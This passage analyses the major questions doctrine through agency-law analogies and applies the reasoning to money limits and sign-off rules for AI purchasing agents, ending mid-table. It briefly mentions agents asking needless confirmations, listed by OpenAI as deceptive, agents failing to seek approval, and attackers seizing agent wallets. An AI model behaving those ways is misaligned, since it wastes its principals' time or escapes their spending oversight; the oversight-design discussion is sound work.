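A fixed number would at least let an agency know, before it spent years on a rule, whether it needed clear authorization, and let Congress know when to write more explicitly. It would also help courts treat like cases alike, whichever party held the White House, and leave judges less room to find a question major because they dislike the policy. Levin's *The Major Questions Doctrine* argues that the existing criteria for invoking the doctrine look arbitrary, perhaps unavoidably, and that the Court has made no serious effort to define its outer limits. Levin adds that the constitutional principle some justices rely on, that Congress may not give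 away its legislative power, offers no basis for separating major rules from minor ones. If that principle forbids an agency to legislate, it should forbid small rules as well as large ones.

Lam nevertheless advises courts against adopting a fixed dollar threshold, such as Biden's $200 million. She recommends examining the economic context of each case, including the size of the affected industries, the number of people affected and the wider consequences. She thinks the executive branch's categories are a useful reference, but that courts should evaluate the facts independently to stay impartial and preserve the separation of powers.

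The history of the threshold supports her point about independence more strongly than her own argument does. Biden doubled the figure by executive order, and Trump halved it by another. If courts had been using it, each President could have changed which of his own rules needed clear authorization. The Congressional Review Act's figure is safer because only Congress can change it, but the head of the White House's regulatory review office still decides which rules meet the definition.

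Agencies could also avoid a fixed line by dividing a policy into several rules, each just under the limit, or by choosing the most favorable estimate. Reagan's order guarded against the first tactic by letting the budget director treat a set of related rules as one. The second is harder to prevent. Credible estimates of the Clean Power Plan's yearly cost differed by a factor of four or more, even when they covered similar years, so it would often be unclear whether a rule crossed the line. Judges would also keep much of their discretion, because they would still decide what to count and over how many years.

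Lam objects to numbers that judges invent. She wants Congress to write explicit thresholds and limits into the statutes that delegate power, which seems the better place for them. The Clean Air Act's limits of 100 and 250 tons gave the Court something definite to enforce in *Utility Air*, and the Trade Act's 15% cap sets the exact maximum for a President's tariff. Congress can choose a number that suits the particular power, while a court would have to choose one for tariffs, rent and power plants alike.

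Courts could still use a number as a floor, presuming that a policy worth less than about $1 billion a year is not economically significant and presuming nothing about policies above that amount. This floor would be consistent with every Supreme Court case that has a usable sum, and it is close to what Reagan's $100 million threshold would be today if it had grown with the economy. Agencies would know that most of their rules are safe from an argument based on cost alone. A challenger could still argue that a rule below the floor was novel, broad or politically important, as *Gonzales* allows.

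## Deciding how much weight the sum deserves

Without a fixed dollar line, a judge needs some other reason to treat a large sum as evidence of what a statute means. The usual reason is that people who delegate tend to keep the largest decisions for themselves, so the larger a decision is, the less likely they meant to leave it to someone else. Justice Barrett gave a full version of this argument in her concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court's student loan case. Researchers have tested its assumptions on people who draft statutes and on ordinary readers, with mixed results.

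### The grocer's apples and the babysitter's trip

Barrett began with the law of agency, under which an agent may do what he reasonably understands the principal to want, given their past dealings, the customs of the trade and the nature of the business. She imagined a grocer who tells a clerk to go to the orchard and buy apples for the store. The instruction has no stated limit, but if the store usually keeps 200 apples on hand, the clerk has no authority to buy 1,000, because a grocer who wanted such an unusual purchase would have said so more directly.

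In her other example, a parent hires a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett accepted that the trip might fit the instruction literally, but thought it "highly doubtful" that the trip fit a reasonable understanding of the instruction, which would cover ice cream or a movie.

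Her argument has five steps.

1. The principal gave a general instruction that could literally cover the act.
2. The act is much larger than what the principal normally wants done under such an instruction.
3. A principal who wanted something that large would probably have said so.
4. The principal did not say so, and nothing in the circumstances suggests it.
5. The agent therefore probably had no authority to do it.

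Much depends on the second and third steps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the grocer sends the clerk to buy apples on 100 days. She wants 200 apples on 95 of them and 1,000 on the five days when the town holds a festival. If she mentions the festival on four of those five days, she wants 1,000 on only one of the 96 days when she just says to buy apples. If she never mentions it, she wants 1,000 on five of 100 such days. The clerk should buy 200 in either case, but the grocer's silence is much stronger evidence that she wants 200 if she usually mentions festivals. If the clerk can see the festival tents going up, he should buy 1,000 even though she said nothing.

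Both examples measure size against what is normal for the principal. A thousand apples is a large order for this store but would be a tiny one for a supermarket chain. Barrett never said what the trip cost, and it was also unusual in kind, because the babysitter took young children out of town overnight. The apples are therefore a cleaner example of the inference from size. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, explains Barrett's view in an essay that shares its title with Levin's article, *The Major Questions Doctrine*. One of his examples also relies on common sense, but not on size. Nobody would take a request to show the children a game to include Russian roulette.

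A stated sum can also widen an agent's authority. Barrett wrote that the babysitter's trip to the amusement park would look more reasonable if the parent had mentioned a budget of $2,000 for the weekend's entertainment. The babysitter would then know roughly how much the parent had in mind to spend, even without any mention of an amusement park. Tickets left on the counter or earlier trips of the same kind would also help. An appropriation can similarly support an agency's claim of authority. If Congress sets aside $50 billion for a program, it is not surprising for the agency to spend $50 billion on it.

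Barrett used these examples to argue for a milder doctrine than the one its critics describe. In her version, a judge may start with some skepticism when an agency claims a large power, but either the text or the context can overcome it. A judge who finds the agency's reading the best one must accept that reading. She wrote that the doctrine is "not an on-off switch". On this view, a large sum is one clue among several, and its weight depends on how sound the five steps are.

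### What congressional drafters expect

The best evidence on whether Congress keeps large decisions for itself comes from Gluck and Bressman's *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013). Over five months in 2011 and 2012, they interviewed 137 congressional staff members responsible for drafting legislation. The group was split about evenly by party and by chamber, and each person answered the same 171 questions.

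Respondents were asked what kinds of gaps or ambiguities drafters intend agencies to fill. Almost everyone (99%) included implementation details, and 93% included matters within the agency's expertise. Only 38% included questions of major economic significance, 33% questions of major political significance, and 28% major policy questions. Majority and minority staff gave similar answers, so the results probably do not reflect which party held the White House. One respondent said of major questions that elected officials "keep all those to themselves", though another admitted that "sometimes you have to punt".

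These answers support the second step, and Barrett cited the survey in her concurrence. But drafters were more willing to leave major economic questions to agencies than either of the other two kinds of major question. More than a third accepted this, which is a large share of exceptions for a presumption. Gluck and Bressman also did not define "major" in dollars, so a respondent could have been thinking of $100 million or $100 billion.

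The evidence for the third step, that Congress would have spoken up, is weaker. Gluck and Bressman found that most drafters did not know about clear statement rules, under which courts expect explicit wording on certain subjects, and did not draft with them in mind. Some drafters are still more specific about sensitive subjects. When asked whether a statute's subject affects how much they leave to agencies, 12% said that complex or technical questions tend to go to agencies while politically controversial ones may not. If they are right, political significance is a better sign than cost that Congress would have spoken up, and the inference is weak when a decision is expensive but technical.

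The survey also fits many of the disputes poorly. Gluck and Bressman asked about gaps and ambiguities, whereas in *Nebraska* the government relied on broad wording that Congress had arguably chosen on purpose. Manning (2015), discussing the survey in the Columbia Law Review, found it illuminating but concluded that it does not overcome longstanding doubts about whether judges can discover what a legislature intended. Textualists often share those doubts. They interpret a statute by how a reasonable reader would understand its words, so evidence about readers should matter more to them than evidence about drafters.

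### Testing the babysitter on ordinary readers

That evidence comes from *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024), for which the law professors Tobia, Walters and Slocum ran three online studies of Americans to find out whether the examples used to defend the doctrine match how people read instructions.

One study tested law professor Ilan Wurman's argument that a text becomes less clear when more depends on it. The 469 participants read about Bob, who goes to make a deposit on a Friday and sees a long line at his bank. He says he knows the bank will be open on Saturday because he was there on a Saturday two weeks before. Among participants told that little depended on the deposit, 95% agreed that Bob knew the bank would be open, compared with 86% of those told that an important check would bounce if he was wrong. Participants then read one of four versions of the bank's posted policy, ranging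 from an explicit statement that it opened on Saturdays to a vague reference to regular business hours. The stakes made no difference to how clear they found the policy.

In the babysitter study, 475 participants read the parent's instruction, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend," and one of five endings. They said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the response was. A later study of 445 people repeated the test.

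| What the babysitter did | Said it violated the instruction | Said so in the later study | Reasonableness, first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a movie | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played card games and did not use the card | 49% | 30% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a movie and watched it alone | 89% | 81% | 3.32 |
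| Hired an entertainer with a live alligator | 10% | 21% | 3.12 |

People thought the trip was a less sensible response than pizza, but very few thought it broke the instruction. Most accepted even the alligator. They did object to spending the money on the wrong person, and many also objected to not spending it at all. A contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, who had shared Barrett's intuition, conceded that the 8% result was evidence against it.

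Other defenders of the intuition questioned the survey. Josh Blackman, a law professor, argued on The Volokh Conspiracy that a road trip with a hotel stay would need express permission, and suggested that parents would see this more readily. In the later study, Tobia and colleagues asked participants whether they had children, and 7% of parents said the trip violated the instruction. About 169 of the 445 participants were parents, so if the researchers assigned the five endings evenly, only about 34 parents read about the amusement park. Even so, a sample that small would be unlikely to miss a large majority who agreed with Blackman.

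Wurman objected to the researchers' question, whether the babysitter violated the instruction, because he thought it invited a literal answer. He expected people to respond very differently if asked what the instruction authorized. In the later study, 85% said that it authorized the trip, but only 57% said that an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow the trip. Tobia and colleagues stress that 57% is still a majority, but it is a much smaller one, and that question is arguably the closest of the three to what a textualist judge asks.

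The design may also have favored the babysitter, because every version of the story ended with the children having fun, which is what the parent had asked for. The trip had no stated price, and no study varied a dollar amount. Tobia and colleagues also did not test the grocer example, in which the clerk knows the usual quantity and so has a firmer reason to doubt that 1,000 apples are wanted. The studies are good evidence that people do not automatically read a general instruction as excluding a large act, but they did not test how people would respond to a known budget or habit.

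Squitieri (2024), in *Placing Legal Context in Context*, argues that the experiments miss Barrett's point because they confuse factual context with legal context. A reader of a statute knows that the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but a story about a babysitter has no comparable legal background. Tobia and colleagues reply that trained lawyers disagree sharply about how much Congress may delegate. If judges can attribute whatever constitutional theory they favor to the "ordinary reader", that standard no longer restrains them. This seems right, though a reader needs very little theory to know that Congress makes the laws.

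The doctrine could survive even if Barrett's account of ordinary language is wrong. Capozzi (2025) defends it partly as a reflection of how readers expect important powers to be delegated, but also as a way to avoid constitutional problems, preserve federalism and keep a healthy balance of power. Under those other reasons, a large sum would instead measure how much power Congress was losing, whether or not Congress had meant to give it up.

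### Large sums that did not decide the case

In *King v. Burwell*, the Court considered the billions of dollars at stake only when deciding who should interpret the statute. The government won despite the amount because it did not affect how the Court read the text.

*Biden v. Missouri* (2022) is a closer test because the Court decided it on the same day as the OSHA vaccination case. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had required hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities that accept Medicare or Medicaid money to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19, with medical and religious exemptions. The rule covered about 10 million workers, and the Court let it take effect by a vote of five to four.

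The majority reasoned that Congress had authorized the Secretary to set conditions for these facilities to protect patients' health and safety, and that earlier conditions had long included infection control. It acknowledged that a vaccine mandate went further, but noted that no Secretary had faced an infection problem on this scale. OSHA had also faced the pandemic, but the Court thought that OSHA's power over workplace hazards did not extend to a general public health measure. Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority both times, so for them the difference was probably how well the rule fit the agency's usual work. The case is imperfect evidence about cost, since the majority never discussed whether the cost was large enough to matter and the OSHA rule covered eight times as many people. But the majority did allow a costly and controversial mandate without requiring unusually explicit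 wording from Congress.

In March 2020, Education Secretary Betsy DeVos suspended payments and interest on all federally held student loans. Congress extended the suspension until September, and the Trump and Biden administrations then continued it under the HEROES Act, the law the government later relied on to cancel debt. Kagan noted in *Nebraska* that the suspension had cost the government over $100 billion and helped more borrowers than the cancellation would have. That cost is about twice the figure the Court used in the eviction case. The majority declined to say whether the suspension was lawful, so the decision does not show whether the suspension's cost would have counted against it.

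Results like these fit a narrower reading of *West Virginia v. EPA*, under which vast stakes trigger the doctrine only if the agency is also claiming a new power that would transform its role. *Major Questions* (2023), in the Wake Forest Law Review, similarly argues that courts should read *West Virginia* together with earlier decisions and reserve the doctrine for extraordinary cases. Levin's *The Major Questions Doctrine* also recommends restraint, because he thinks the Court has not adequately justified the doctrine.

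The narrower reading would protect routine but expensive decisions, such as annual Medicare payment rates, but it is not quite what the Court has said. Roberts listed history, breadth and significance as reasons to hesitate without requiring all of them, and Barrett wrote only that a delegation becomes less likely as more of the signs appear. The reading also works only if novelty means a new kind of power. In *Nebraska*, Roberts wrote that the Secretary had never before claimed powers "of this magnitude" under the Act. If an action counts as new just because it is bigger than earlier ones, a large sum can establish novelty as well as significance.

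### Kagan on broad words and large emergencies

Kagan's dissent in *Nebraska* mainly attacks the third step, the assumption that Congress would have said more if it had wanted something so large. She argues that Congress often uses broad words because it wants to delegate broad power. It cannot list every form of relief for every future emergency, so it leaves the choice to an official. After passing separate student loan laws for the Gulf War and the September 11 attacks, Congress wrote the HEROES Act to cover all national emergencies so that it would not have to pass another law each time.

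Kagan tested the majority's reading with a hypothetical. Suppose terrorists set off a radioactive bomb that forces millions of people out of Chicago, and the Secretary cancels $10,000 of debt for each affected borrower. She thought this would plainly be lawful, and that the Secretary had followed the same legal steps for COVID-19. The main differences were the number of borrowers and the political controversy, and the statute sets no limit based on either.

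A large emergency also changes what counts as a normal response, and the agency knew it was acting in one. Kagan noted that the government had spent over $5 trillion on pandemic relief, so $430 billion was less than a tenth of the total.

Kagan had imagined asking the Congress of 2003 whether the Secretary could give more relief when an emergency did more harm, and could not believe that it would have said no. Roberts replied with a different question, whether the Secretary could abolish $430 billion in loans "as a pandemic winds down to its end", and could not believe that Congress would have said yes. Both guesses are plausible, but Kagan's question left out the sum, and Roberts's left out the harm that the sum was supposed to repair. A fair question would ask whether Congress would have allowed $430 billion of relief for an injury of the size that borrowers had suffered.

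The HEROES Act sets a standard for answering that question by allowing the Secretary to do only what is necessary to keep affected borrowers from being worse off financially, in relation to their loans, because of the emergency. In a footnote, the majority doubted that cancellation met this standard, since the government had already concluded that pausing payments would be enough, but it did not decide the case on that basis. Kagan disagreed with the footnote but wrote that it would have been a far better ground, because a ruling on it would have left the Act usable in later emergencies. She seems right that it was the better ground, since a sum out of proportion to the problem is stronger evidence of overreach than a sum that is merely large.

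The same standard makes a policy's benefits relevant, which they usually are not in major questions cases. When Congress has made the scope of a power depend on the size of a need, the benefits help show how far the power extends.

Barrett had named two signs of overreach: a minor provision used to support a major power, and an agency working outside its usual field. Kagan replied that the power to "waive or modify" was the whole point of the HEROES Act, and Barrett herself agreed that the Secretary was not operating entirely outside his usual domain. Much of the remaining evidence of overreach was the size of the plan, the modesty of earlier waivers and the public controversy. The argument for overreach therefore depended more on the sum in *Nebraska* than in most of the other cases. It is hard to say whether the sum could have decided the case, because the majority also concluded that the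 plan failed on an ordinary reading of the Act.

Kagan warned that by the next year the Court might find the Secretary of Health and Human Services unable to run Medicare because of the program's "enormous" economic impact. Under Barrett's approach, a large Medicare payment rule is as ordinary as the grocer's 200 apples, because Medicare is always enormous. Roberts's comparison of the loan plan with all federal discretionary spending would not protect Medicare in this way, since the program would look large on that scale every year.

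### Kavanaugh and the larger power

Kavanaugh, dissenting in the tariff case, agreed with Roberts that the stakes were vast. They disagreed about whether IEEPA clearly authorized the tariffs, so the dollar amounts could not help settle the dispute.

One argument for the tariffs would have made their size count in the President's favor. IEEPA lets the President prohibit imports altogether, and a complete ban on a country's goods can do more economic damage than a tax on them. If Congress plainly granted the larger power, the cost of the tariffs is a weak reason to think it withheld the smaller one. In *Learning Resources*, six justices of the Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that tariffs differ from the listed powers "in kind, not degree". A tariff, unlike a ban, takes money from American importers for the Treasury. That is a good answer, but it depends on the nature of a tax,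 so it would apply equally to a tariff that raised very little.

Kavanaugh also argued for exempting tariffs from the doctrine because they are a tool of foreign affairs, and one of Barrett's variations on the babysitter story helps explain that argument's appeal. If one parent leaves the children with the other for the weekend, the trip to the amusement park raises no doubts, because the parents share authority. The President has his own constitutional powers in foreign affairs, so he looks more like the other parent than a babysitter. But the government conceded that he has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. That put him in the babysitter's position on tariffs, and Roberts could cite the limits in Congress's earlier tariff laws as evidence of past dealings between Congress and the President.

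### When a sum adds information

A judge who counts novelty, breadth and cost as separate signs may be counting one fact several times. In *Utility Air*, the $147 billion in permitting costs comes to about 6.1 million permits at $24,000 each. A judge who has already counted the millions of new permits as a sign of breadth learns only the cost per permit from the total. Similarly, an unlimited power to tax everything the country imports will always involve enormous sums, so the trillions of dollars in the tariff case confirmed how broad the power was and added little else.

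The dollar amount is more informative when an agency has used a power before and only the scale is new, as when a clerk who has often bought apples buys far more than usual. A surprisingly low figure can also be useful, because it suggests that a rule is less sweeping than its opponents claim.

As a rule of thumb, a judge could first set the money aside and describe what kind of act the power involves, who is doing it and how many people it covers. If that description already shows a power the agency has never had, the sum is mostly redundant and deserves little extra weight. If the power is a familiar one, the judge should compare the sum with earlier uses of it, allowing for the size of the problem each time. A sum several times larger than before is a reason to look for a budget, a cap or another sign of the scale Congress expected, but it alone should not defeat a reading that the text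 and context otherwise support.

For the student loans, the result depends on which earlier use of the statute the judge compares with the cancellation. The cancellation was so much larger than the minor waivers of 2003 that a ratio would not be useful. However, its cost of about $400 billion was at most four times that of the payment suspension, which cost over $100 billion. That is a little less than the fivefold order of apples in Justice Barrett's grocery clerk hypothetical.

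## Setting money limits for an AI agent's sign-off

A grocery clerk who doubts that the store wants 1,000 apples can call the grocer. An agency that doubts its own powers has no similar way to check, because Congress can answer only by passing another law, and a court usually rules after the agency has acted. An AI agent, like the clerk, can stop and ask before it spends the money, and the person who gave it the task can often answer within minutes.

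### What carries over from agencies

Agencies and AI agents both work from incomplete instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has not chosen the website, the customers or the marketing methods, so the agent must use discretion, much as the CDC had to decide which measures were necessary to stop a disease from spreading. The $100,000 caps the agent's total investment, but the instruction leaves open whether the agent may spend it all on a single shipment of phone cases.

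Kolt also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an AI system will often push to an extreme whatever its user cares about but forgot to mention. A money limit is a simple way to mention cost, which is easy to forget.

The doctrine's aim of keeping Congress's powers with Congress doesn't apply to an AI agent's spending limit. An office manager who lets an agent spend $5,000 without asking can withdraw that permission the next morning, so her limit only has to protect her money without taking too much time.

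A court that doubts an agency's authority presumes there is none, but an AI agent that can reach a person mostly needs a rule for when to ask. The court's presumption is useful when nobody answers. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for programmers who build agents, describes direct questions that users typically answer within minutes and approval requests that can wait for months. In its sample code for expense claims, the software reminds the approver after 4 hours, escalates to a manager after 24, and stops without paying if nobody answers within seven days. Treating silence as a refusal is reasonable for a payment that can wait a week. If delay would cause harm, the principal should decide beforehand what the agent may do without approval.

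### Authority to spend

Barrett starts from the law of agency, which defines authority exactly. Under the summary in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, based on what the principal has communicated. Open Casebook quotes a further section, which extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, and includes a question about what an instruction to fix some brakes would cover. The instruction would surely cover ordering brake parts, but not opening a laboratory to invent better brakes.

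This definition suits an AI agent that shops online. The agent's belief has to come from the principal, so a claim on a seller's web page that most customers prefer the premium plan can't create authority. The belief also has to be reasonable when the agent makes the purchase. An agent that received permission in January to reorder a brand of printer ink shouldn't rely on that permission after the office has replaced its printers.

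A money limit makes the principal's wishes clearer. If the principal tells the agent to ask before spending over $500, the agent can't reasonably believe it may spend $600 without asking. But a limit doesn't authorize everything beneath it. A $40 purchase that has nothing to do with the task is still unauthorized, just as a cheap regulation can exceed an agency's powers.

A private instruction also gives incomplete protection, because sellers don't know about it. Under apparent authority, a principal may have to honor a deal if the seller reasonably believed that the agent had authority and the principal's own conduct led to that belief. A company that gives an agent its name, account and payment card has probably done enough to create that belief. A card that declines charges above $500 therefore protects the company better than an instruction to stay under that amount.

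The Restatement defines an agent as a person, so it is unclear how far courts will apply its rules to software. Kolt uses them mainly as a source of principles for designing and regulating AI agents. One principle is that an agent must sometimes ask the principal to clarify an instruction. Legal scholars noticed long before AI agents existed that these questions take up the principal's time and can defeat the purpose of delegating. Kolt suggests training agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, which would make them more likely to ask. That would help, but the agents would still need a way to tell which questions are worth the interruption.

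### How organizations limit spending

Organizations have long had the same problem with employees, and many solve it with signing limits that rise with rank. The table compares limits from Florida State University's *Signature Authority Policy* (2026) with those the University of Connecticut (UConn) publishes for its academic side.

| Position | Florida State | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | Up to $10,000 | Under $250,000 |
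| Associate vice president | Up to $50,000 | Under $100,000 |
| Vice president | Up to $1 million | Under $1 million |
| Provost | Unlimited | Any amount, though the board may have to approve $1 million or more |

A dean in Connecticut can sign contracts about 25 times as large as a dean in Florida can. The gap suggests that these limits depend more on each institution's habits and tolerance for risk than on the characteristics of a $10,000 contract.

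Both universities also make exceptions that depend on the kind of contract. At Florida State, an employee may not approve a transaction of any size that benefits the employee's own family. At Connecticut, the athletics director can sign contracts of up to $5 million for games against other universities but must report them to the board afterward. The general counsel can sign for any amount but must first consult the president or the board chair on amounts above $250,000. For some payments, then, a report after the fact can take the place of sign-off.

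The federal government uses two main dollar thresholds for purchases. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) raised both on October 1, 2025. Up to the micro-purchase threshold, now $15,000, an employee with a government purchase card can usually buy without seeking competing offers. Up to the simplified acquisition threshold, now $350,000, contracting officers can use simpler procedures. To skip full competition on larger contracts, an agency generally needs approval from more senior officials as the amount passes $900,000, $20 million and $90 million. The $15,000 and $350,000 thresholds were still the latest in the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* in August 2026. They may change, because Wakeman (2026) reported in June, in *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules*, that a wider rewrite of the purchasing rules had reached formal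 proposals.

The micro-purchase threshold has risen sixfold from $2,500 in 1994, while consumer prices have slightly more than doubled. More than half of the increase came in 2020, when the threshold went from $3,500 to $10,000. A statute also requires an inflation adjustment every five years, whereas the $100 million threshold for major rules has never been adjusted for inflation. The micro-purchase threshold is still $2,500 for services that fall under a federal wage law, but for purchases that support the response to an emergency it is $25,000 domestically and $40,000 abroad.

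The FAR Council counted past awards to estimate the effect of the latest increase. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, agencies made an average of about 562,000 awards a year worth $10,000 or less, and about 49,000 worth between $10,000 and $15,000. Raising the threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 therefore put only about 9% more awards under it. A company could run the same count on a year of an AI agent's payments before choosing a limit, because the number of sign-off requests depends on where the payment amounts cluster.

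### What the limit counts

Price is the easiest thing to count, but it can mislead. Florida State counts a contract's value over its whole life, including renewals, so software at $30 a month for three years is a $1,080 purchase. An agent that looked only at the first payment would treat it as trivial.

The possible loss can exceed even the total commitment. An agent that buys the wrong $200 insurance policy may leave an office uninsured against fire. Worst-case loss is closest to what the principal cares about, but it is hard to estimate and easy to exaggerate, like the cost of a statutory power with no ceiling. For ordinary purchases, total commitment is probably the best measure. When price is a poor guide to the possible damage, as when an agent shares customer records or accepts legal liability, the principal should require sign-off for that kind of act, whatever the price.

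In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends sorting an agent's actions by their impact and how easily someone can reverse them. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifies a person of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval of anything high-risk or irreversible. AWS sets no dollar amounts. It warns that treating every action alike will either slow routine work "to a crawl" or let a serious decision through unreviewed.

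For payments alone, the principal can directly cap the possible loss. Fireblocks, whose software holds and moves digital currency for businesses, advises customers to keep little money in an agent's wallet and refill it on a schedule. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't spend more than the wallet contains.

### Per action, per task or per period

Federal purchase cards have a single-purchase limit and a monthly limit, according to GSA SmartPay's *Card/Account Holders and Approving Officials Purchase Training*. The single-purchase limit reduces the damage from one big mistake, but a monthly limit is needed to keep many small ones from adding up. The monthly limit is more important when software makes the payments. An AI agent limited only to $100 per payment could make 500 payments of $99 in an afternoon and spend $49,500.

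Payment systems for AI agents limit spending over much shorter periods than a month. Fireblocks recommends an hourly or daily cap as well as a cap on each payment. AWS's *Create a payment session* shows a developer giving an agent $100 for 60 minutes, after which the service blocks further payments even if money is left. AWS does not count failed payments against the budget.

A per-task limit requires a definition of a task. *Split Purchases*, guidance for federal cardholders, defines a purchase as the total quantity and price known at the time. An employee who learns of needs one by one may buy each item separately, but if the employee collects requests and buys once a day, the day's requests count as a single purchase. GSA SmartPay gives the example of Joe, who needs 100 widgets and asks the store to ring them up as two transactions so that each stays under the limit. This breaks the rules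 because he knew from the start that he needed all 100. The same definition would work for an AI agent if its records show what it planned to buy when it placed the first order.

An agent may also pass work to other agents. Florida State lets an official delegate signing authority to only one person, who can't delegate it further, and the written delegation expires after at most three years. An AI agent with a $500 limit that starts five helpers should have to divide its $500 among them, rather than give each one a $500 limit.

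### A fixed sum or a share of the budget

A limit set as a share of the budget scales with the principal's spending, much as the store's usual order did for Barrett's grocer. Five percent of the monthly budget is $75 for a household that spends $1,500 and $400 for an office that spends $8,000. A share also needs less updating for inflation if the budget keeps up with prices.

A sign-off threshold set as a percentage of the budget works badly for very large budgets. Five percent of a hospital's $2 million monthly supply budget is $100,000, and a manager would gladly spend three minutes checking a doubtful payment of that size. Answering the agent's question takes no longer when the budget is larger. A fixed sum therefore seems better for deciding when a single payment needs sign-off, and a share of the budget seems better for capping the total over a day or a month. The principal should calculate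 the share from the whole budget, not from what remains, or the agent will ask more and more often about payments of the same size toward the end of the month.

### Who sets the limit and what enforces it

A program coordinator sets the limits on a purchase card, and the payment system automatically declines any transaction above them. This is a sounder principle than that of Reagan's 1981 order, which let each agency certify its own authority.

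Current controls for AI agents mostly copy those on the cards. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains how the payment company's customers can require a reviewer's approval for certain actions. An administrator chooses an action, such as issuing a refund, and can add conditions about the amount, the number of requests in a given period, and whether a team member or an AI agent made the request. Stripe recognizes an agent by the special access key its owner gave it. When a condition applies, Stripe either blocks the action or holds it until a reviewer approves it, and an unanswered request expires after 14 days. Users can't approve their own requests, and the administrator can require approval for changes to the approval rules.

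Stripe treats agents more strictly than people. It has default approval rules for six agent actions, including refunds, payouts and currency conversions. Its customers can modify or delete these rules. For four kinds of action, including payouts and currency conversions, approval rules are available only for requests from agents.

Fireblocks warns its customers that its payment agent has no built-in spending limit. If the wallet has money, the agent will pay whatever a seller quotes unless one of the company's separate policy rules prevents it. These rules can reject a payment or send it to a person's phone for approval, and they still work if an attacker controls the computer that runs the agent. Fireblocks also recommends requiring two people to approve any change to the rules. TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase* reports that AWS likewise enforces its session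 budgets in its own infrastructure.

AI developers have also trained models to ask for confirmation before acting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that should ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In OpenAI's tests, it asked before 91% of the actions that called for confirmation, which the company considers an underestimate, and before every financial transaction. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some high-stakes tasks, such as transfers between financial accounts. It refused 89% of those in tests, compared with 98% for one version of an earlier agent, Operator.

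| System | What it limits | What happens at the limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA SmartPay | Each purchase and each month's total | Automatic decline | Payment system |
| Stripe | Amount or number of requests, for chosen actions | Wait for a reviewer, or block | Stripe's servers |
| Fireblocks | Each payment, each hour or day, and the wallet balance | Reject, or wait for a person | Policy rules outside the agent |
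| AWS | Total for a session of fixed length | Refuse further payments | AWS infrastructure |
| OpenAI (2025 agent) | Any purchase, whatever the amount | Ask the user | The model's training |

Training a model to request approval is useful because it can flag a purchase that is cheap but odd, while a payment system that checks only the amount can't. But even a model that requested approval every time it should have in a test may not do so for the next purchase, so the hard limits belong in software that the model can't change.

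OpenAI's rule for purchases in effect sets a money limit of zero. That is a sensible default when the developer knows nothing about a new user's habits, but it would be tiresome for an office that makes 40 small payments a month. In later tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from March 2026, OpenAI checked for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" and listed it among deceptive behaviors.

### When a question is worth its cost

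A simple rule shows how the considerations fit together. It is an illustration, not an industry standard. Let

- p be the chance that the principal has authorized the act,
- L be the loss if the principal has not,
- r be the share of that loss that the principal can recover, and
- c be the cost of asking.

If the agent acts without asking, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p. The mistake costs L, of which the principal gets back rL. The expected loss is therefore (1 − p)(1 − r)L. Asking costs c whether or not the act was authorized, so the agent should ask when

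(1 − p)(1 − r)L > c.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)(1 − r) gives the money limit, c / [(1 − p)(1 − r)]. If a question takes three minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, c is $3.

| Type of purchase | p | r | Money limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no refund | 0.97 | 0 | $100 |
| Unfamiliar, no refund | 0.70 | 0 | $10 |
| Familiar, 90% recoverable | 0.97 | 0.9 | $1,000 |

The limits differ by a factor of 100, although asking for sign-off always takes the same effort. Whether a purchase is familiar and refundable can matter as much as its price.

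The cost of asking, c, should include the cost of delay. If the price of a flight is likely to rise by $40 before anyone answers, c increases from $3 to $43, and the limit for a familiar purchase without a refund goes from $100 to about $1,430. The same logic supports the higher micro-purchase threshold that federal purchasing rules allow in an emergency.

A larger payment increases L. If it is also larger than this principal's usual payments, it is evidence about authority too, and it lowers p. These effects are easy to confuse, but a large sum can make it worth asking the principal even if the instruction is no less clear. Bob, the bank customer in the study by Tobia and colleagues, would have been wise to telephone before relying on the posted hours with an important check, however clear those hours were.

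The agent should apply the rule to the total of all payments that depend on the same reading of its instructions. Suppose it plans 30 nonrefundable orders of $90 each, with p at 0.97. The expected loss on one order is $2.70, slightly less than the $3 cost of a question, so an agent that considered each order separately would never ask. But if one misunderstanding would make all 30 orders wrong, the expected loss is $81. Likewise, a $20 monthly charge doesn't justify a question by itself, but a year of such charges does, because one question can settle them all.

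The rule assumes that the person who answers is always right, and that a 3% chance of losing $100 is no worse than a certain loss of $3. The second assumption fails for very large sums. With p at 0.9999 and no refund, the limit would be $30,000, and a small firm might not survive the one mistake in 10,000. Such a firm also needs a hard cap, however confident the agent is. If there is a record of what the principal has approved, p should come from it, because a wrong p is one of the main reasons money limits fail.

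### An office purchasing agent

Suppose an office of 30 people gives an AI agent $8,000 a month and tells it to keep the office supplied and pay the regular bills. Each question the agent asks costs $3 of the office manager's time. The table applies the rule to five payments. The probabilities are invented, and the manager would correct them as she approved and refused payments.

| Payment | L | p | r | Expected loss | Ask? |
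|---|---|---|---|---|---|
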